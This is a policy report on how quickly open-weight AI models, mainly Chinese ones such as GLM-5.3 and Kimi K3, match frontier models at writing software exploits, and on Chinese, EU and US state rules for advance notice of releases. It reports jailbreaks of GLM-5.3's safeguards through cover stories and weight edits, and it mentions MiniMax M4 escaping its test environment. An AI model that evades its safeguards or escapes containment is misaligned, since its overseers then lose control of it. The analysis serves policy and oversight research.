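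Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it expected other developers to reach the same ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the head start. Finding a flaw is quicker than getting every user to install the repair, so attackers may still be able to exploit many of these vulnerabilities.

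In July, UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 weeks later. The Anthropic researchers tested it on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that the two institutes had used on Kimi K3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced working end-to-end exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and that Mythos Preview did so in 56.

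GLM-5.3 launched on 14 August, 129 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so the lag on this test was a little over four months. With 30 days' notice before the announcement, W would have been 159 days. Executive Order 14409 did not exist when Mythos Preview was announced in April, and it is unclear how much notice the government had. Z.ai had said it would release the weights two weeks after launch, so defenders had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the first downloads.

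The difference between 50 and 56 is well within chance, so the test does not show that Mythos Preview is better at this task. It also does not show that the two models are equally dangerous, because GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from five flaws that it exploits reliably or from forty that it exploits now and then. Anthropic reports that in an earlier round of the benchmark, Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws when results from two versions of the test were combined. A comparable count for GLM-5.3 would be a better measure of how much software it threatens than its success rate is.

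The comparison is also with a model from April. In Z.ai's own August figures, GLM-5.3 scored more than 20 points below Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Memorized code may also have raised both models' scores.

Other results also suggest that GLM-5.3 made a real jump. Kumari reports that on Anthropic's internal test of attacks on compiled programs, it took full control of the program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome exploit from public information about two known flaws. That took eight hours of the model's work, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in API charges.

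Experts ran those sessions, so the results provide little evidence of what a beginner could do. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. But CAISI found a similar lag. Epoch AI also reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

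GLM-5.3's weak safeguards make its abilities easier to misuse. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against the safeguarded Claude models. According to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, GLM-5.3 refused openly malicious requests but agreed in 64% of cases when the request came with a cover story. The researchers also altered the weights to weaken its refusals, and the model kept most of its normal abilities.

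### Why the lag changes

American officials and companies often attribute the narrow gap to distillation, in which a developer trains on a leader's outputs and can skip some of the leader's work. Axios reported that researchers at Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, so if the suspicion is correct, Z.ai collected GPT-5.5's outputs and trained on them within that time.

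Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. It is unconfirmed whether Moonshot denies this, and DeepSeek's denial covers only the last phase of V3's pre-training, in 2024, but none of this is public proof.

Kimi K3's uneven results give the accusation some indirect support. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so copied answers would include a lot of general programming but few exploits. A model trained on those answers could do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. But a developer that copied nothing and trained little on security tasks would get the same pattern.

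Distillation explains GLM-5.3's hacking ability less well. Ordinary customers could not query Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 matched it on ExploitBench within 129 days. Z.ai might have distilled GPT-5.5 instead, which was available through an API from April, but the most useful answers would have been the hardest to obtain. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggests that a developer can improve hacking ability quickly through its own training.

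Published methods made it easier to train models to write exploits. DeepSeek's R1 paper described how to train a model on problems that a program can mark automatically. Exploits suit this method because a program can check whether an attack took control of its target. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai moved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without a new base model, through more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. When a developer can improve a model that quickly without training a new base model, outsiders have few large training runs to look for.

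The leaders probably still have an advantage in chips, but followers need far fewer of them to reach a level others have already reached. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher less than seven months later. Epoch calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, though even a large error would still leave a large gap. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover. If he is right, the controls have lengthened the lag less than intended.

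Leading developers can change the lag by withholding models. A model that ordinary customers cannot query is harder to distil, which should slow followers down. But withholding also leaves the public with older American models, which outside developers can match more easily. When GLM-5.3 launched, Axios noted that Chinese open models with strong hacking skills might reach the public sooner than American ones.

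Withholding a model from the public can also make notice more valuable. If a developer shows officials a model in April and releases it publicly in August, n is about four months instead of 30 days. An outside developer could then release a comparable model weeks before the leader does, and the government would still have had months to prepare. The government gets this extra time only if the developer shares the withheld model with it. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, so the British government gained nothing from that delay.

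### Using the lag as a forecast

Benchmarks can make a follower look closer than it is. DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of about two months for V4 Pro, while CAISI's imply about eight. With 30 days' notice, W would be about three months by DeepSeek's results and about nine by CAISI's. UK AISI, by contrast, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models it tested, which would make the true lag shorter than its estimate.

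A developer can trail the leaders on average but have almost no lag in a particular field. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both reached 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects.

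The lag in hacking ability depends on the task. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 0.7 points higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. Baptista and Chen of Reuters note that nobody had independently verified these results. If they are accurate, an outside developer was already level or slightly ahead at finding flaws, and notice about the next American model would have given little or no warning of that skill. Mythos 5 was well ahead at building attacks, completing 181 tasks in two hours while GLM-5.3 completed 130 in six.

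The gap is even wider for long attacks that a model must plan itself, such as Irregular's scenarios, although Realtid reports that the best open result on those scenarios rose from one completed to three in two months. A government that planned around an average of four months could therefore act too late on flaw-finding and too early on complex network attacks. UK AISI's estimate also covers only hacking, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities.

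The lag behind the leading developers can be used to estimate roughly when a level of ability will spread, but not to tell which developer will reach it, when that developer will release a model or whether the weights will be public. Alibaba, for example, has kept its largest recent models closed, so it could match a leading developer's model without making its own available to download.

Even rough estimates of the timing can be wrong by months. Officials who applied UK AISI's 2025 range of 6 to 10 months to Mythos Preview would have expected an open model to match it between October 2026 and February 2027. Strait's range of five to seven months would have put the match in September at the earliest. By Anthropic's test, the match came in mid-August with GLM-5.3, more than seven weeks before AISI's range began and more than three weeks before Strait's. By Epoch's hacking index, no open model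 seems to have matched Mythos Preview even by mid-October.

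## China's registration rules and notice between governments

Chinese developers that have no duty to notify the US or UK government must still file their public AI services with China's internet regulator, and since 16 October 2026 they must also register some technologies with the Commerce Ministry before exporting them. The Chinese government may therefore know that a model is coming when Western governments can only estimate. How much it learns depends on what each rule requires developers to submit, and neither rule provides for telling a foreign government.

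### Filing a public AI service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must assess its security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this includes almost any public chatbot. The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024. If a company builds a product on a model that someone else has already filed, it goes through a lighter procedure with the provincial office.

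A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national standard, set out the tests. The company checks samples of its training data for illegal material. It then tests the model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 risks including inciting subversion of the state, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

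These tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells the Chinese public. Webster likewise describes China's rules for services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. The 2024 standard advised companies to watch for misuse involving malware and weapons but set no pass mark for either, so a model that is very good at attacking browsers could still pass every test in it.

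The filing duty does not cover weights published abroad. The measures exempt developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, and uploading files to Hugging Face, an American site, is not such a service. Most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, so the regulator usually knows them. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and MiniMax were among the first to complete the filing, in August 2023, but each filed a service with its filters in place, not the weights alone.

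### Two measures in one announcement

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, the draft would prohibit the export of six AI technologies and require a licence to export 17 others. The announcement also created a registration duty that applied immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

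ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier catalogue revision that came with interim registration. It suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. The ministry similarly said, in published answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, that it wants to understand demand for these exports and guard against risks.

A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry may add other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that were under way on 16 October. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

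| | Interim registration | Draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Position in early December 2026 | In force since 16 October | Proposed, with no known adoption |
| Duty | Register a listed technology before exporting it | Get a licence for a restricted technology; do not export a prohibited one |
| Use through an API, app or website | Not among the named cases | Outside the controls on large models |
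| First publication of weights | Probably registrable | Automatic licence if restricted |
| Weights already public | Probably exempt, since the draft list excludes them | Exempt |

Registration does not amount to permission, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the two as the same or rely on the draft's exemptions before the ministries adopt them. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it is also unsettled which technologies the rules will cover and which activities a company must register. No published account of the duty to register seems to mention a minimum wait between registering and exporting.

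The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have adopted the catalogue by early December. On 17 November, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still described the additions as proposed. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, expects the final scope to depend on the comments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also treats the changes as a proposal. Both law firms, however, may have written their notes some weeks before posting them.

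### The draft's tests for large models

The draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, network design and methods for faster training or use.

| Test | Chinese models that met it by 20 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations of training compute | None, by ChinaTalk's account | Unconfirmed |
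| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Yes, with 2.8 trillion |
| A place in the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | Fourth on one ranking, thirteenth on another |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Some American rules also use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but few Chinese models would reach it soon. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

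The size test matters more for now. Chinese developers are short of chips, and many build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%, for each piece of text. Such a model can pass two trillion parameters with far fewer than 10^26 training operations. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could avoid the test by stopping just short of two trillion. Alibaba seems to be aiming well above that threshold, since it announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

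The ranking test is the vaguest. A model meets it by placing in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. 天极网's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro，蝉联全球最大开源模型* reports that K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, but IT之家 puts it thirteenth on Agent Arena. According to Akin, the ranking at the time of export is the one that counts, so a rival's launch could push a model out of the top ten within days.

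Press and legal accounts differ on whether the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, says they do, while Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat models trained on such data as a separate entry. The lawyers' reading is probably right, since ChinaTalk reads the draft the same way. It would make the restriction much broader, because a model would need a licence on size alone.

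The Commerce Ministry does not count use through an API, an app or a website as an export, because the foreign customer gets the model's answers but not the technology. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would be an export. Installing it on the company's own cloud servers abroad would also be an export, but could qualify for an automatic licence.

Publishing open-source technology could also qualify for an automatic licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's assurance that such exports could proceed upon registration. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts anyone yet knows what this means in practice. Colville also thinks compliance work could delay or prevent deals between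 Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

The easier licensing applies only to restricted technologies. One of the prohibited entries covers AI that generates malicious code, meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure or core government systems. If officials applied that entry to a general-purpose model with strong hacking capabilities, its developer could not get a licence, automatic or otherwise. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that it may matter whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for such sensitive uses. On that reading, the ban would not cover an ordinary coding model, however good it was at building exploits.

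A developer may need a licence to publish its weights, but the controls exempt public technology, so they no longer apply to the weights once they are published. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the catalogue becomes final.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the registration duty

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week after registration began and published the weights 12 days later, so the whole release fell under the interim rule. The model's size puts its weights on the draft list. Offering it through an API was not one of the cases that require registration. It is less clear whether publishing the weights for free required registration, because the published list of cases does not mention free publication.

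The licence is the best evidence that publication counts as an export. Metro Libre reports that it lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. A company in Beijing that grants those rights to a user in London is licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and the rule does not exempt licences granted free of charge. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example of a registrable export. ChinaTalk says the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source publication. The draft's offer of automatic licences also makes sense only if the ministry regards publication as an export.

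Free publication of a listed model probably requires registration. A developer could object that the named cases describe dealings with a particular foreign party, while an open release is available to everyone, including people in China, and that the ministry did not name open publication. A developer could also argue that the exemption for public technology covers an open release, but this argument is weak because the weights are not yet public when the company uploads them.

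A report about two other companies supports that conclusion. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and then finished open-sourcing and licensing their technology for use abroad. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* and United Daily News' *大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權* both relay the announcement. The account described a registration and did not mention a government licence or a safety review, so the announcement does not show that the government cleared the two companies for deployment abroad.

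It also named no models. ChinaTalk found that no DeepSeek model had passed two trillion parameters by 20 October, so DeepSeek may have registered because of a ranking or another entry on the list, or as a precaution. MiniMax had published its M3 weights in June and did not launch M4 until December. Its registration may have concerned a smaller model or a licensing deal with a foreign company.

Both companies finished within six days of the duty taking effect, which suggests that the ministry did not examine the technology closely. State media also had a reason to publicise the speed, because foreign commentators were asking whether China was about to restrict AI exports. United Daily News reports that MiniMax's shares rose almost 17% in one day around the time of the announcement.

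No registration by Moonshot seems to be publicly known. The state broadcaster's account appeared the day before K3.1 Pro's launch, so the absence of Moonshot from it is not evidence either way. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covers the release without mentioning registration. That omission is weak evidence that the company did not register, since there seems to be no public register to check. MiniMax M4 will be another test, because it has more than 2.7 trillion parameters and its weights have yet to be released.

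### What Beijing learns

Beijing may learn less from a registration than a Western reader would expect. ChinaTalk describes a form that asks for the recipient, the user and end use, the technology's code on the list and its level of secrecy. These details would help officials trace a sale but not judge whether a model could break into a hospital network. If Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro only when it was ready to publish the weights, the ministry would also have received the form after the launch, when customers were already using the model and the company had announced a date for the weights. A Western government with access to the register would have learned little from it.

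The register could be more useful for a model such as GLM-5.4, whose developer has announced no release date for its weights. It would still give little warning if the developer registered on the morning of the release.

Beijing probably learns more through direct contact with companies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, cites the agency's July report that the authorities had discussed possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks also covered unreleased models. When officials discuss an unreleased model with its developer, they can ask for details not covered by any export form.

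Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he concludes that officials did not regard those releases as an unacceptable risk. This is reasonable, though officials may also have failed to examine some models closely. Their view could change as open models improve. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, told the South China Morning Post that China might come to the same conclusion as the United States, that the strongest models are too dangerous to release openly (Shen, 2026).

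### What Chinese developers have promised

Some Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises, including one international set. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign.

The signatories promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold a model back if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks that year, none of them Chinese.

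Under the Seoul text, companies should also give trusted parties, including "their respective home governments", details that are too sensitive to publish. Z.ai's home government is China's, so the company could keep this promise in full without telling the American or British government anything about an upcoming model.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks and be more open about their safety measures. The commitments did not include notice to foreign governments. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot's own pledge not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. That pledge limits what the company will release but does not commit it to telling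 anyone beforehand.

### The US-China channel

With no such promise from the companies, notice would have to come from the Chinese government. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports, which could provide a route for such notice. Axios dated the American announcement to 25 September. The US government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government's statement uses the name China-US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

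The public accounts do not seem to define an incident or mention notice of new models. An attack by an AI system that had escaped its developer's control would presumably count. The planned release of a strong open-weight model probably would not, even if it made such attacks more likely. As described, the channel is for events that have already begun. Both governments could agree to use it for release notices too, and officials would at least know whom to contact. Britain is not a party to it and would depend on Washington to pass on anything useful.

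### Proposals for notice between rivals

Chinese and Western scientists have proposed rules closer to advance notice. In October 2023, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called on governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, they proposed that national AI safety authorities cooperate on model registration, disclosure, incident reporting and emergency planning. If both countries adopted such rules, each government would hold comparable information about its own developers, but the two would still have to agree on what to exchange.

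*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) borrows ideas from arms control. Its proposals include crisis hotlines, incident sharing, documents describing a model's abilities and limits, joint testing exercises and shared evaluations. Rivals could begin with the easiest of these, which do not require handing over a model.

Arms control also offers a direct precedent for notice. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice must include the planned date, the launch area and the expected area of impact, but the country giving it does not have to explain how the missile works. China and Russia made a similar agreement in 2009. An equivalent notice for AI might include the release date, whether the weights will be public and a summary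 of the results of hacking tests.

A public model release is as visible to the other government as a missile launch, so that government would know when it should have received a warning and did not. It would find the results of hacking tests harder to check until it could test the model itself.

Beijing has some reason to agree to a notice arrangement. The Commerce Ministry worries about criminals and other non-state groups getting AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and in a statement on 16 October it called for dialogue with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. People who want to attack Chinese systems could also use a strong open-weight model. A notice would also give away few secrets if the developer planned to publish within days.

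Notifying the United States of Chinese releases would show Washington how quickly Chinese developers were catching up, and American officials could use that to argue for tighter controls on chips. Detailed test results might reveal flaws that either country's intelligence services could exploit before anyone fixed them. Beijing might also fear that if it promised to inform the United States, Washington would come to claim a right to object.

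The US government would like to receive such notices but has reasons not to send them. Executive Order 14409 promises developers confidentiality, and in September the White House did not want even Britain to see new American models first. Telling the Chinese government about new models would be much harder to defend at home.

The two governments could avoid some of these problems by exchanging notices only about open-weight models, whose weights will soon be public anyway. But the burden would fall almost entirely on China, because its developers release nearly all the strongest open-weight models. China would probably want something in return, perhaps early warning of what closed American models can do to Chinese networks, which is the information the US government has been most reluctant to share.

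## Laws and controls that could reach an outside developer

Suppose a Chinese developer uploads the weights of a frontier-level model to Hugging Face. The developer has no agreement with CAISI or UK AISI, and any form it filed with China's Commerce Ministry stays in Beijing. Some Western laws may still apply to the developer, and others apply to companies it relies on, such as hosting sites, cloud providers and chip suppliers. Very few of these laws would give governments information before the upload. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its notices go to Brussels, and no public arrangement seems to pass them on to Washington or London.

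### The EU's notification duty

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies outside the Union. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer acting commercially does this when it first uploads a model to a public repository for download in the EU, even free of charge. The developer, not the site that hosts the files, then has the duties of a "provider". The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

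A developer can try to avoid a provider's duties under the EU AI Act by clearly prohibiting distribution and use of its model in the EU. Tencent's licences for some of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU. If another company then builds such a model into a product for the European market, that company may become the provider and take on the duties instead. The exclusion does not stop people in Europe from downloading the model files.

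The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Since developers allocate chips in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate the total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. For a two-month run, about as long as DeepSeek needed for V3, the Commission would receive the notice at least six weeks before the developer could release the weights.

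According to a recital reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, this information is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

Officials would learn fairly little from the notice itself. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. It need not include a release date, the results of hacking tests or a plan to publish the weights. Officials might learn more from a provider that disputes the classification, because it must also supply information such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the model's size, design and training methods.

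The duty also fits poorly with how Chinese developers have recently improved their models. The Commission considers a model to be the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main pre-training run starts. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so if it had already notified the Commission of GLM-5.2, it would not have had to send a second notice about GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability. Z.ai would have had to keep assessing the risk, but the Commission might have learned of the jump only by asking or by reading about it.

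### The limits of the open-source exemption

Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from notification. The Act's open-source exemption removes the duties to prepare technical documents, to inform companies that build on the model and, for foreign providers, to appoint a representative in the EU. A provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. None of these exemptions apply to a model with systemic risk.

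The licence must also be open. According to the European Commission, a developer loses the exemption if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users or charges for commercial use above a certain scale. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which requires larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, would probably fail this test. GLM-5.3's safety review for very large hosts is more likely to pass, because the guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions that do not unfairly target particular users.

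The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers more time to bring older models into compliance. The deadline is 2 August 2027 for models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek's V3 and the original R1.

### What Brussels has asked for

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The Commission says its AI Office can now request information, request access to a model for testing, require measures against risk and issue fines. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office prefers to begin with informal technical talks, which it has held with providers since 2025.

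The European Commission then sent companies formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, outside testing and monitoring, and another about copyright and training data. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

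Virkkunen confirmed in an October interview that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that several of them received binding requests. The public accounts do not name these companies or specify which questions they received. A request about training data would do little to help the Commission judge whether a model could attack a company network. It is also unclear whether the Chinese companies replied, although ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that companies had answered the first requests by November and that the AI Office was analysing their replies.

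No public record seems to show that a Chinese provider has notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk. This is only weak evidence that none has, because providers send notifications privately. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of such models, subject to trade secret protection, so the list should eventually show some of the models that providers have notified.

Companies can sign the voluntary code of practice to show how they comply with the Act. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list, and TechInformed noted in 2025 that none was on the first version. A developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

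If a developer ignores these requirements, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a start-up with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody notified it about. Designation would give it a firmer basis for demanding information, but if the developer uploaded the model without warning, designation would come after the weights were public. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model and have the files taken off a website, but it could not recover copies people had already downloaded.

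Even companies that cooperate do not keep the European Commission fully informed. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents involving AI agents from the press, although OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions because it still lacked an overall picture. It would presumably know less about a developer with no European staff and no history of talks with the AI Office.

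### MiniMax M4 and the compute thresholds

Whether the Act requires a notice depends on a figure that outsiders can only estimate. For pre-training, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

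MiniMax M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them at a time, as 72news.ru reports. Each training token therefore takes about 6 × 66 billion, or 396 billion, operations. Dividing the thresholds by this number gives

10^25 ÷ (3.96 × 10^11) ≈ 25 trillion tokens

10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^11) ≈ 250 trillion tokens

MiniMax does not seem to have disclosed how many tokens it trained M4 on. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. M4's pre-training would have used about 5.9 × 10^24 operations with as much data as V3, or about 1.4 × 10^25 with as much as Qwen3. The first figure is below the EU threshold and the second is above it, but both are far below the threshold of 10^26 in the American state laws.

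This calculation omits reinforcement learning, which used to make little difference. DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as much chip time as training V3. The omission may now be large, since MiniMax plans to raise reinforcement learning's share of its computing power to 50%. If a model's training compute were split evenly between pre-training and reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^25 after about 13 trillion tokens of pre-training and 10^26 after about 126 trillion.

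The formula also leaves out the computation used to generate artificial training data and the extra computation needed to process very long texts. The AI Act counts reinforcement learning and artificial data generation towards the total, so a regulator cannot calculate that total from a model's size and token count alone.

A frontier-level model can stay below the threshold. By the same formula, V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens give about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, and R1 added only a little. Even if the notification duty had applied in January 2025, R1 would not have triggered it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it would first have to discover what the model could do. Distillation makes it easier for a capable model to stay below the threshold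 because it reduces the computing power a developer needs.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither exempts a developer merely for being foreign. Illinois' SB 315 also concerns frontier developers, but its final terms and effective date are unconfirmed. The table compares these laws with the AI Act.

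| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Information before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | None | Notice within two weeks of knowing the model will qualify | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
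| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Registration of the developer, which need not reveal a coming model | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The California and New York laws probably don't apply to the Chinese developer in this example because of their compute threshold. By the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, the largest Chinese training runs used twice as many operations as the European threshold but far fewer than the California and New York threshold. The revenue threshold would also exclude some start-ups, though not Alibaba. Both laws could apply if Chinese developers train much larger models, as Alibaba plans to.

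Under SB 53, California would usually learn of a new frontier model when the public did. The law requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model, so the developer can wait until release day. The quarterly summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services could give earlier notice, because they cover catastrophic risks from a developer's use of its own models, which may include unreleased ones. However, a developer could still finish and publish a model between two summaries.

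Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's deadline is shorter if lives are in imminent danger. An incident during testing could bring a model to officials' attention before release. These rules might cover M4's escape from its test environment, which MiniMax disclosed, but only if M4 meets the thresholds.

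State attorneys general enforce these laws in court. A developer with American offices or paying customers has much more to lose in such a case than one that only uploads files from Beijing, and a state would struggle to collect a fine from the latter.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

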